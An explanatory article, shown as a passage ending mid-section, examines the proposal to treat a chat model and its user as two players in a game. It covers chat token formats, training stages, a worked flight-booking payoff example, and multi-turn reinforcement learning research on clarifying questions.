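# Language models as agents in conversation: the two-player game description of user and assistant

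## The claim that a chat model is a player, and the terms it uses

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that a developer has trained to write the assistant's side of a conversation. The user and the model take turns writing. In *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games*, Liu, Sun and Li (2024) proposed treating this exchange as a game with two players, the user and the model. Tools from game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide) and from research on learning agents would then apply to it. How well the proposal fits depends partly on what the model's half of a conversation consists of, which looks rather different inside the software than in the chat window.

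### From a question to a string of tokens

Suppose a user types "What is 2 + 2?" and the assistant answers "2 + 2 = 4." The screen shows two messages from two parties, but the network receives a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text (words, parts of words, punctuation) that a language model takes in and puts out, each with its own number. OpenAI's guide to the format of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, gives the sequence for this exact question. It starts with a marker that opens a message, followed by the word "user", a marker that ends this heading, the question, and a marker that closes the message. The input then ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant".

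The network then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. In OpenAI's example, the output begins with a line of working, normally hidden from the user, that identifies the task as simple arithmetic. The answer follows in eight tokens, which cover its digits, signs, spaces and full stop. A ninth token marks the end of the turn, and when it appears the software stops the loop.

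If the user then asks "What about 9 / 2?", the software replaces the end-of-turn token with an ordinary closing marker and deletes the hidden working. It then adds the new question in its markers, opens another assistant message, and gives the network the whole string again. A turn is everything one side writes before the other side may write, so this conversation has two turns by the user and two by the model, all in one string.

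The boundary between the two sides is a formatting convention that the application enforces. OpenAI (2024) wrote in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, that the application sets the role attached to each message, while the model generates the content and the signal that its turn is over. Developers mark the boundary in different ways. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model family whose first version separated the parts of a conversation with a Markdown-style heading and whose second version used a dedicated token. Some formats also have more than two roles, such as the gpt-oss format, which has five, including one for the application's developer and one for the output of tools such as a weather service.

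### How developers train a chat model

Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer gathers a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web, and has the network predict each token from the tokens before it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and some calendar trivia. A base model given a question about the capital of France might continue with questions about the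 capitals of Germany and Italy.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token procedure on different text. The developer collects example conversations, formats them with the role markers, and trains the network on them. Usually the developer masks the user's tokens, so training adjusts the weights only to make the assistant's tokens more probable. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's direct predecessor to ChatGPT, needed about 10,000 examples at this stage. Tülu 3, a later model whose developers published the full procedure, used about a million, most of them written by other language models.

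Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chat model on human preferences rather than example answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer uses these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to give any answer a single score. The chat model then answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage. The InstructGPT team used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final optimisation. According to Lambert, developers in 2026 also add long rounds of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and several train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and merge their skills into one model.

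### Agent, policy, reward, return, game

The proposal takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, where an agent is whatever selects the actions. Lambert introduces the other terms with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. The situation at each moment is the current temperature, and the two actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is the score for one step, which is 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as turning the heater on with probability 1 whenever the room is below 70°F. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. If sixty of the hundred readings in a run are within two degrees of the target, the return is 60. The thermostat learns by trying actions and shifting its policy towards those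 that raise the return. At first the heater goes on and off at random and the temperature swings widely, but over many episodes the policy becomes sensible.

A game needs a second agent. If the room has a tenant who prefers 62°F and can open the window, how close the thermostat gets to its target depends on the tenant's actions, and the tenant's comfort depends on the thermostat. This mutual dependence makes the situation a game, whether the players' returns agree, conflict, or do some of each. But if the tenant follows a fixed habit, such as opening the window at eight every morning whatever happens, the tenant is part of the thermostat's environment, like the weather, and the problem again has only one agent.

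### What Liu, Sun and Li propose

Liu and two colleagues at ByteDance Research begin by observing that systems such as ChatGPT typically behave like agents when they answer requests. User and model take turns acting, they write, "with each attempting to maximize their individual internal goal". They define an action as a single token and the model's policy as the set of next-token probabilities that the network computes. In their account, pre-training also fits this description, since it trains the model to imitate an average second player. Fine-tuning then trains it to imitate an ideal one, and RLHF uses rewards to improve its policy.

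They then stretch the game description quite far, treating attacks on a chat model as play by a hostile first player and careful prompting as play by a cooperative one. They also suggest that two models training against each other might reach superhuman ability in language, as the program AlphaZero did in Go.

Liu and colleagues released the text in February 2024 as a position paper, which argues for these claims but reports no experiments. They did not train a model under the game description or compare such a model with one trained in the ordinary way. Some of their suggestions would be fairly easy to test, such as the idea that rewriting pre-training documents as questions and answers would improve the resulting model, but they leave that question to other researchers.

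The detailed account of training also differs from the general picture. When Liu and colleagues interpret the three stages, they hold the user's policy fixed, which they say reduces the game to a reinforcement learning problem for one agent. The user then becomes part of the environment. So the part of the paper closest to what developers do makes the least use of a second player, and the case for treating a conversation as a game has to come from elsewhere, mainly from what happens when the user adapts too.

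The phrase "internal goal" is also somewhat suspect. In the formal part of the paper, whoever writes down the game gives each player a reward function, whereas an internal goal would be inside the player. The paper gives no argument for moving from one to the other.

### Three claims of different strength

At least three separate claims can hide in the sentence "a chat model is a player in a game":

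1. A conversation between a user and a chat model can be written as a game.
2. Developers can usefully treat the chat model as a player when they train it.
3. The trained model has an objective of its own and selects its outputs to achieve it.

We can call these the descriptive claim, the training claim and the objective claim. Someone can accept the descriptive claim and reject the other two without contradiction. A program that answers every message with "Tell me more." shows this. It can fill the assistant's role because it writes when its turn comes, it has a policy (that sentence, with probability 1), and a modeller can assign a return to every conversation it takes part in. The modeller can even choose a reward that makes the program play perfectly, such as one point for every "Tell me more." The program fits the notation even though it is one fixed line of text and has no part that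 could hold a goal.

For any observed behaviour, a modeller can write a reward that the behaviour maximises. We therefore learn very little about a chat model by finding such a reward after the fact.

The thermostat is a harder case than the script because it responds to its surroundings and has a target. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it the simplest artefact that can be described in terms of beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains that it is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions of it. In the paper's calculation, an observer starts with even odds that a system is a device (best described by a rule from inputs to outputs) or an agent (best described by the function it optimises), then updates the odds while watching what the system does.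 In a toy grid world with four possible goals, this method classified some paths as the work of a device and others as the work of an agent.

Their other example is closer to a chat model. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. The rule that produces its moves is an enormous list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is four words. A goal may likewise be the shortest summary of a chat model's behaviour. But the calculation uses only behaviour, and its result depends on the observer. A high probability of "agent" therefore means that the goal description predicts well, and does not show whether the network represents the goal.

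Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a stricter test, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. The paper also counts the whole process of reinforcement learning as an agent, since retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy with its weights frozen generally does not count.

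The training claim differs from the objective claim in nearly the same way. Developers adjust a chat model's weights to increase reward, so the training can reasonably be described as goal-directed, but the resulting weights don't necessarily contain a goal. A chat model is a less clear case than a thermostat, however, because a user can state in the prompt that some action now has a different effect, and the model's output may well change without retraining. Testing is needed to find out how far such changes go and whether a stable objective lies behind them.

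Other definitions classify the thermostat differently. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says it is not an agent because it only compares two temperatures and never weighs what the difference matters for. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) says the answer depends on choices the observer makes, such as where to put the boundary of the system and what to count as its goal. An observer of a chat model faces the same choices, and could take the system to be the network alone, the network with its sampling software, or the assistant character whose lines the network writes. The objective claim is therefore better stated without the word "agent", as a claim about an internal objective, meaning a goal that the trained model itself represents and selects its outputs to achieve.

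### What would count as evidence

The descriptive claim needs no experiment. It holds if someone can specify the players, their actions, the order of play and the payoffs without contradiction, though people can still dispute how much of a real conversation the specification leaves out. *GTAlign* (2025) shows how easy it is to write such a specification. It describes a conversation as a game in which the user and the model each get a payoff of 1, although an outcome worth 3 to both is available, and it has the model write the payoff table when a message arrives. The table is text the model generated, so the payoffs it lists for the model don't measure any goal the model may have.

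To test the training claim, a developer would train one model using the game description, for instance against a user who adapts, and another by the ordinary procedure with the same data and computing budget, then compare how well each serves people. Similar experiments exist for games in the everyday sense. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) sets up a game between two language models that take strict turns, treats the dialogue so far as the state of play, and trains each model to raise its own return. It targets activities such as board games and competition for resources, where the rules determine who did well. Ordinary conversation has no score, so gains in these games carry over to chat only if someone can also define and measure the user's return.

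Evidence for the objective claim has to come from the trained model with its weights frozen. Researchers can change the effects of the model's outputs, describe the change in the prompt, and check, across settings very unlike the training data, whether the outputs shift as they would if the model had a particular goal. They can also search the network's internal activity for a representation of the goal, alter it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. A high score from the reward model is weak evidence, because training can raise the score by instilling many good habits, each suited to the situations in which it earned reward, without giving the model a goal.

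## A conversation written as a game tree

Liu and colleagues represent a conversation as an extensive-form game, the form game theorists use when players move one after another. The game is easiest to picture as a tree, where each node is a situation and each branch leaving it is a possible move. A path from the root to a leaf is one complete play of the game, in this case a whole conversation.

### The parts of the game

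A state *s* is the string of tokens the two sides have written so far. The player whose turn it is takes an action *a* by choosing the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Adding that token to the end of the string gives the new state. This step is deterministic, so all the uncertainty in the basic game comes from how the players choose.

A player function P(s) gives the player who moves at each state, with 1 for the user and 2 for the chat model. In Liu and colleagues' example, the string starts empty and P(s) = 1. The user chooses the tokens of "Who is Harry Potter?" one at a time, then an end-of-turn token, after which P(s) = 2. The model writes thirteen tokens, including a final end-of-turn token, and the user starts a new question.

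The conversation ends at a terminal state *z*, a leaf of the tree. The end-of-turn token only passes the move to the other side, so the modeller needs a separate rule for when play stops. Real chats rarely provide one, because people usually stop typing once they have what they need. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) models negotiations between two language models as games, and either caps the number of messages or has another language model judge whether the conversation has finished.

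Each player *i* has a reward function rᵢ(s, a), which attaches a number to every move, including the other player's moves. The return Rᵢ(z) is the sum of these numbers along the path to *z*. Each player also has a policy πᵢ, and the probability of a complete conversation is the product of both policies along its path:

d(z) = product of π(a | s) over all moves on the path, using π₁ where the user moves and π₂ where the model moves

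If a user sends a certain question with probability 0.2, and the model gives a certain answer to it with probability 0.5, that exchange has probability 0.1. A player's expected return is then the average over all possible conversations, weighted by how likely each one is:

Rᵢ(π₁, π₂) = sum over all *z* of d(z) × Rᵢ(z)

Both policies appear in d(z), so neither player's expected return depends on its own policy alone.

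The returns also determine the type of game. In an identical-interest game, R₁(z) = R₂(z) for every conversation. In a zero-sum game, R₁(z) + R₂(z) = 0, so one player gains exactly what the other loses. All other games are mixed-motive games, in which, as Liu and colleagues put it, the players may work together to make a cake bigger and then disagree about how to cut it.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies (π₁\*, π₂\*) that meets two conditions:

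- R₁(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ R₁(π₁, π₂\*) for every user policy π₁
- R₂(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ R₂(π₁\*, π₂) for every model policy π₂

These conditions mean that neither player gains by changing its own policy while the other's stays the same. They don't cover gains from both players changing their policies together.

### A flight to Portland

Suppose a user writes "Book me a flight to Portland" to an assistant that can buy tickets. Of the people who send this message, 70 per cent mean Portland, Oregon, and 30 per cent mean Portland, Maine. A correct booking gives both players a payoff of 10, a wrong one gives both −10, and a clarifying question reduces each player's payoff by 1.

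The first move in the tree belongs to "chance", the game theory term for a mover that is neither player. Chance picks Oregon with probability 0.7 or Maine with probability 0.3. On both branches the user sends the same sentence. The model can then book Oregon, book Maine, or ask which one. A booking ends the game. If the model asks, the user names a city and the model books it.

| The model's plan | User wants Oregon (0.7) | User wants Maine (0.3) | Expected return |
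|---|---|---|---|
| Book Oregon at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Book Maine at once | −10 | 10 | −4 |
| Ask, then book the city named | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Booking Oregon at once gives 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Asking first gives 10 − 1 = 9 whichever city the user wants. The gap of 5 is the value of the information in the answer minus the penalty for asking.

The payoff of 9 depends on the user giving a clear and honest answer. The players are in a Nash equilibrium when the model asks and books the city named, and the user answers honestly, since neither can get more than 9 once the user has sent that first message. The game also has a worse equilibrium, in which the model never asks and the user would give useless answers if asked. Both then get 4, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

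### What happens when the user's policy stays fixed

Suppose the user's policy π₁ stays the same whatever the model does. The user's branches are then chance events whose probabilities π₁ determines. After the model asks "Oregon or Maine?", the user replies "Oregon" with probability 0.7 and "Maine" with probability 0.3.

This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a problem for one agent. An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Liu and colleagues get those probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens the user produces between one of the model's moves and the next. The remaining problem is to find the π₂ that maximizes R₂(π₁, π₂) for the given π₁, with the user as part of the environment.

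The best move still depends on how the modeller assumes the user will behave. Suppose only a fraction *q* of users answer the question clearly, whichever city they want, and the rest reply "Portland, like I said." With the second group, the model has to guess Oregon, for an expected return of 4 − 1 = 3. Asking is worth 9*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 + 6*q*, which beats the 4 from booking at once if more than one user in six answers clearly.

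The fixed-user version leaves out any change in the user's behaviour that the model causes. If an assistant asks about every booking, people may learn to write "Portland, Oregon" from the start, or they may get annoyed and stop reading its questions. Either way, π₁ changes, and the assistant policy that was best for the users' old behaviour may be wrong for the new behaviour. The game form can represent this change, but a single MDP that assumes the old behaviour cannot.

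Researchers often accept the loss because the one-agent problem is much easier. In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) modeled two-party conversation as an MDP, with the other speaker as part of the environment. They froze a language model, Llama-2-7B-chat, and trained a small planning network to steer each of its messages. In simulated social scenarios of three rounds, with GPT-4 as judge, steering raised the average score from 3.24 to 3.59. GPT-4 in the same role scored 3.53, and its difference from the steered model was well within the margin of error. The gain over the unsteered model is some evidence that planning across turns helps, at least with a partner that doesn't learn.

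### Is a move a token or a message?

The game that Liu and colleagues define has a branch for every token, so the tree is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 2 × 10⁴² strings of nine tokens, the length of a reply to "What is 2 + 2?" Each of the three moves in the Portland example groups many paths through this tree. "Ask" stands for every string of tokens that amounts to asking, and its probability is the sum of theirs.

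The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a policy over tokens always defines a policy over messages. The descriptive claim therefore works whether we treat each token or each message as a move.

The choice matters more in training. If the reward arrives only at the end of an episode, the training algorithm has to determine which of possibly thousands of tokens contributed to it. *Stratagem* (2026) cites this difficulty as a reason to treat each complete response as one action. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, identify another problem, which affects the critic, a second network that estimates the expected return from the current state. At the token level, a state usually grows by one token, but between responses it grows by a whole block of outside text. They argue that this mixture pushes the critic towards an average value that fits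 neither case well. When each response is one action, every state is the history plus a new message. In their experiments on a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle, this version trained better with the same amount of computation. The models were small (1.7 to 7 billion parameters), and neither task had a person replying, so the results support using the larger unit but don't show that it improves chat.

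Some researchers combine the levels. *ATPO* (2026), a paper on medical dialogue, uses a high-level process whose actions are whole responses and, inside it, a low-level process whose actions are tokens. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a whole command, such as "go south", as the action but assigns the reward token by token. The end-of-turn token gets the full reward and the other tokens get zero, because the environment carries out a command only once it is complete.

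Hidden reasoning is hard to fit into the token version, which requires each new state to be the old string with something added. When the software deletes the reasoning between turns, as with gpt-oss, the new state doesn't meet this requirement. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) avoids part of this problem by counting only operations that reach the environment as actions, though the training algorithm still adjusts the probabilities of the reasoning tokens.

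Gemp and colleagues use a still larger unit as a move, an instruction from a short list, such as one of four tones to use when trading fruit or a day to propose for a meeting. A game-theoretic solver picks the instruction and a language model writes the message. Limiting the moves to a short list makes the tree small enough to solve. Across 200 generated debates, scored 0 or 1 by a language model, a player gained 0.106 on average by switching from unguided play to the solver's advice. Once both players followed the advice, the gain from abandoning it was only 0.024, so the advice was close to an equilibrium.

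However, the equilibrium covers only the instructions on the list, and the language model doesn't always follow them. In the debates, a separate model could recognise the intended style of argument in 75 out of 100 messages. Because each move is an instruction, the player making the decisions is the solver, and the tree treats the language model's wording as a chance event.

### The intent is missing from the string

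Liu and colleagues' basic game has perfect information, meaning both players can see everything relevant that has happened. They treat hidden information as an extension. The Portland example needs this extension from the first message, because the assistant can see the words "Book me a flight to Portland" but not the user's intent.

A modeller could try to keep perfect information by adding the user's intent to the state that both players see. The assistant would then book the right city every time and earn 10, and asking a question would only reduce its reward by 1. This version therefore leaves out the case where the assistant doesn't know the intent and the most sensible thing it can do is ask.

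The modeller could instead leave out the intent and average each reward over everyone who might have written the same text. Booking Oregon at once then gives a reward of 4, and asking still gives 9, because a user who answers "Oregon" wants Oregon. These numbers are right, but they depend on the user's policy. If users started to answer carelessly, the modeller would have to rewrite the reward function, whereas a game's rewards are supposed to stay the same while the policies vary. The user in this version also has no intent to communicate, only a 70 per cent chance of typing one word rather than another. This is good enough for a one-agent problem with a fixed user, but it describes a two-player game poorly.

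The usual way to fix the one-agent description is to use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent receives observations instead of the full state, and can use them to form a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. In the Portland example, the belief starts at 0.7 for Oregon and 0.3 for Maine, and the user's answer changes these to 1 and 0. Liu and colleagues use the same idea to explain why careful prompts help. A better prompt leaves the model less of the state to guess. They also suggest that a model's written reasoning helps it infer the hidden state before it replies, though they don't test this.

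If the user is also a player, the fix is to model the conversation as a game with imperfect information, as Gemp and colleagues do. Each player has an information state, which contains the public conversation and the player's private information, such as the days they are free to meet. The two Portland nodes, one for each city, belong to a single information state for the model, so it must use the same policy at both.

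There is some evidence that people in a small language game behave roughly as this form suggests. *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (Khani, Goodman and Liang, 2018) describes a puzzle that 168 pairs of people played online. Both players saw a grid of coloured shapes and had to find one with a given letter and digit, such as B and 2. One player could see only the letters and the other only the digits. They took turns sending at most two English words, and either could end the game by clicking on a shape. In the paper's formal version, both players get the same payoff and every action reduces it, much as in the Portland example.

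Khani and colleagues' statistical model of a player plans ahead, infers the partner's private information from their words, and assumes that the partner is strategic too. It predicted people's behavior better than versions that left out the planning or the assumption of a strategic partner. But Khani and colleagues also expected the game's optimal strategy to be far from human communication. Their players also had a clear goal and instructions to think strategically, which may not be true of someone chatting about a holiday.

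### Moves outside the conversation

Once a chat model can use tools, the state has to include the part of the world that the tools affect. For example, booking a flight changes an airline's database, and the tokens in the request don't determine whether a seat was available. Sometimes the user can also change that part of the world.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer service in this "dual-control" setting. In a typical task, the user complains that mobile data isn't working. The assistant can look up the account and enable roaming, but only the user can turn off the phone's airplane mode, so the assistant has to get the user to do it. A task counts as solved if the final state of the simulated phone and accounts passes a check, for instance that the service status is "connected".

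The formal description is a decentralised POMDP, in which several agents each observe part of the state and share one reward. A state combines the assistant's database, the user's phone and the history of the interaction. On each turn one player acts by sending a message or calling a tool.

To measure the effect of splitting the tools between user and assistant, Barres and colleagues also ran tasks with the assistant in control of every tool. Success rates were around 20 percentage points lower when the assistant had to guide a user instead. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the gap may have changed since. Part of it may also come from the simulated user, a language model with an error rate of 16 per cent (6 per cent for critical errors). Even so, the comparison suggests that coordinating with the user was difficult in itself, apart from working out the repair. A text-only game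 would leave out that difficulty.

The benchmark nominally has two players, but its simulated user doesn't try to maximise anything. It follows instructions, uses its tools when the assistant asks, and never plans a solution. Only the assistant is evaluated. In practice this is again a one-agent problem with hidden information, set in a harder and more realistic environment than plain text.

### Dialogue systems before language models

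Describing a conversation as a decision problem is an idea much older than ChatGPT. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert argued that any dialogue system can be described by its states, actions and strategy. With further assumptions about costs and state transitions, this description becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), and an algorithm can learn the best strategy from data. Their objective function combined several aspects of a dialogue that matter for the application. They made the descriptive claim for a single agent about 24 years before Liu and colleagues, and also applied it to training.

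Later systems had to handle speech recognition errors, such as "Boston" being transcribed as "Austin". *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews designs that handle such errors with an explicit probability model of what the user might have meant. These designs then use rewards to optimise the policy. Exact optimisation was computationally intractable, so engineers had to approximate.

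These systems were built as agents. One that booked flights would have a slot for the destination, a stored belief of 0.7 for Oregon and 0.3 for Maine, and a short list of possible acts. Its engineers would have written down the reward for a correct booking and the penalty for asking a question. If it asked "Oregon or Maine?", they could find the stored belief and trace the question back to the comparison between 9 and 4.

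Nobody designs a chat model with a destination slot or a stored list of payoffs. A model that asks "Oregon or Maine?" may have learned something that does the same job, or it may ask because assistants in its training conversations asked questions like that, and we can't tell which from the question alone.

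## What training rewards, and over how many turns

A chat model that asks "Oregon or Maine?" learned to do so in training, either by copying conversations in which assistants asked or because asking earned a higher score. In Liu and colleagues' game, pre-training and supervised fine-tuning are behaviour cloning, and RLHF is reinforcement learning against a fixed user. Behaviour cloning means learning a policy by imitating recorded actions, with no reward, so they treat pre-training documents as approximate records of a huge number of two-player games.

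### Whose behaviour does the model clone?

Most documents don't record conversations. A tax code, a news report and most of a novel have no second player. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that pre-training data isn't formatted as the actions of two players. They suggest that delimiters, such as the tags in a web page, could show where a question ends and an answer begins. This is plausible for a forum or a page of frequently asked questions. For other text, someone would have to assign each sentence to a player, and ordinary pre-training doesn't include that step.

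The mapping is slightly inaccurate even for a document that consists of a question and an answer. In the paper's example, the training loss covers all 16 tokens, including those of the question, so the network learns to write the user's side as well as the assistant's. It would be more accurate to say that pre-training clones every participant, which also explains why a base model may continue a question with more questions.

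Fine-tuning fits the description better than pre-training does, because the developer usually masks the user's tokens and the model clones only the assistant. Liu and colleagues' claim that the cloned player is optimal is doubtful. They give the same formula for fine-tuning as for pre-training, so only the choice of examples can make the cloned player better than average. A policy is also optimal only relative to some return, and fine-tuning has none. The cloned player is roughly as good as whoever wrote the examples, and other language models wrote most of the examples for Tülu 3.

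### Why imitation is not reward maximisation

Liu and colleagues also give a table that translates reinforcement learning terms into language modelling terms. It lists the log-probability of the next token as the reward, which conflicts with the idea of behaviour cloning.

Suppose that in the training text, "a flight to Portland," continues with "Oregon" 70 per cent of the time and with "Maine" the other 30 per cent. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to "Oregon". Imitation maximises the average log-probability of the recorded words:

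0.7 log *p* + 0.3 log(1 − *p*)

The weights 0.7 and 0.3 come from the data, and the model can't change them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the words itself, so its own probabilities become the weights. If the reward is the log-probability of the word it produced, its expected reward is:

*p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

| Probability of "Oregon" | Imitation: average log-probability of the data | Reinforcement learning: average reward |
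|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| 0.99 | −1.39 | −0.06 |
| 1 | minus infinity | 0 |

At 70 per cent both formulas give −0.61, which is the highest value imitation can reach but close to the lowest for the policy that earns rewards. That policy does best by always giving one answer, which earns it 0 even if the answer is "Maine".

A modeller could instead fix the rewards by the frequencies in the data, so that "Oregon" always earns log 0.7, or −0.36, and "Maine" always earns log 0.3, or −1.20. The best policy then writes "Oregon" every time rather than imitating the data. To make the 70/30 policy the best one, the modeller has to add a bonus for unpredictability (the policy's entropy). The total is then 0 for the 70/30 policy and −0.36 for always writing "Oregon". So imitation can be written as a reward problem, but the reward differs from the one in the table,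 and the modeller chose it to fit the behaviour, as with the program that only writes "Tell me more."

The horizon is the number of future turns whose rewards count when an action is chosen or trained. Imitation has no horizon because it involves no return. A cloned model can still behave as if it looked ahead, because it copies people who did. If the people who wrote the examples asked questions because they expected useful answers, the model learns to ask questions in similar situations.

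### One turn or the whole conversation

RLHF does have a reward, and the mapping is largely right for it. The update that Liu and colleagues describe changes the probability of each action according to Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*. The effect of the update therefore depends heavily on which future rewards the return includes.

In standard RLHF, the episode ends after the model answers one prompt. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) formalise this in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* as a decision problem with a horizon of 1. The user moves only once, before the model answers, so the fixed first player in Liu and colleagues' description is little more than a list of prompts.

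In the Portland example, the number of messages the developer scores changes what the model learns to do, even though the user and the payoffs stay the same. If the developer scores only the assistant's first message, booking Oregon earns 4 on average, while asking earns −1 because the correct booking comes one message later. Training then makes the model book Oregon. If the developer scores the first two messages, asking earns −1 + 10 = 9, and training makes the model ask.

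This comparison somewhat understates what single-turn training can do. A person comparing the two replies can foresee that the question will probably lead to the right booking and mark it as the better reply. A reward model trained on such judgements might score the question at about 9 rather than −1. The rater has in effect estimated Q, and a model that learns from good estimates of Q can choose replies for their later effects even though each training episode ends after one message.

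So single-turn training doesn't have to produce a short-sighted model. Whether it does depends on how well raters predict the rest of the conversation, which is hard because they have to predict the model's behaviour as well as the user's. Suppose that, after asking, the model books the city the user names with probability *c* and otherwise books the wrong one. Asking is then worth −1 + 10*c* − 10(1 − *c*), or 20*c* − 11, which exceeds the 4 from booking at once only if *c* is above 0.75. A rater who sees only the question has to guess *c*. Training also changes *c*, so a judgement that was right at the start may be wrong later. Lang and colleagues raise both problems.

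Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that annotators tend to favour complete but presumptuous answers over clarifying questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give an example in which a language model is the judge. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides it immediately, but the function also removes common words, which the user never asked for. The other reply asks what the user needs. The judge rated the presumptuous reply as more helpful. When Wu and colleagues scored the same replies by simulating the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher. They chose this single example as an illustration, so it shows that a judge can make this mistake but is little evidence of how often that happens.

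### Testing the reply

Lang and colleagues tested whether a judge's foresight is enough. They trained a small language model to play a teacher, with another model as the student. The teacher had to find out how the student preferred to learn, such as through class discussion. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, judged which teaching was better.

The first teacher learned from comparisons of single replies, in which the judge was told to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. The second learned from comparisons in which the rest of the conversation was simulated after each of two replies and the judge compared the outcomes. The third learned from judgements of complete conversations. With the same kind of reward-model training for all three, the third teacher won 60 per cent of comparisons against the first and 59 per cent against the second, as judged by a model smaller than Gemini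 Ultra. When Gemini Ultra judged, the third teacher's win rate against the first was 55 per cent for a model with 770 million parameters and 82 per cent for one with 3 billion.

The single-turn teachers did fairly well. The one trained on the judge's foresight beat a purely imitative teacher 84 per cent of the time, according to the smaller judge. So the reply is partly right, but training on complete conversations did better. No humans took part in these experiments, and the models are tiny by current standards, so the gap may be a different size for a modern chat model with human raters.

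Lang and colleagues also propose a method of their own, multi-turn preference optimisation, which drops the reward model and works directly with the probability that a judge prefers one complete conversation to another. It looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest rival π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π is preferred to π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, and the best version of the method beat multi-turn training with a reward model in 71 per cent of comparisons at the smaller model size and 86 per cent at the larger. But the players in this game are two versions of the teacher, and the student is part of the environment. Game theory helps to rank possible assistants here, so the result doesn't support describing the conversation itself as a game between user and assistant.

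In another of their experiments, the model played a car dealer and the return was the sale price. A longer horizon can make a model better at whatever the return measures, but getting a higher sale price isn't obviously good for the customer.

### Labels from simulated answers

Zhang and colleagues kept the usual format, in which training compares two candidate replies, but changed how the preferred reply is chosen. They used factual questions that may have several readings, each with its own answer. For each reading, a simulated user replies to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answers. The clarifying question is scored by the share of these users who get the answer they wanted. In the Portland case, with one user for each city, booking immediately would satisfy one user, while a good question could satisfy both. If a question and a direct answer score the same, the direct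 answer is preferred, which discourages unnecessary questions.

They compared this with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 measures how well the system's answers match the ones users wanted. The models in the table always ask before they answer.

| Training of the model that asks | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
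|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Plus preferences from the single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Plus preferences from simulated future turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn reward model helped with Llama 2 and made little difference to the other models, while the simulated turns raised imitation's score by 5 to 7 points. This is decent evidence that the reward model was poor at identifying useful questions. But it only compared questions with each other, so the table doesn't show whether it would have scored a direct answer higher.

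Part of the gain may also come from the set-up. GPT-4 played the user in the test and had seen the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer outright, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. Scores rose even on questions with only one reading, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that clarifying questions help more generally. But a real person who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so can't hint at it.

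They also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. These models asked on 56 to 61 per cent of the questions and scored between 24.3 and 29.1, below the models that always asked but above those that always answered directly.

### CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues extended the idea to open-ended work such as writing a document. For each candidate reply *m*, they simulate how the conversation might go on and score the result. The "multiturn-aware reward" is the average of these scores:

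MR(m) = average of R(conversation so far + m + simulated future)

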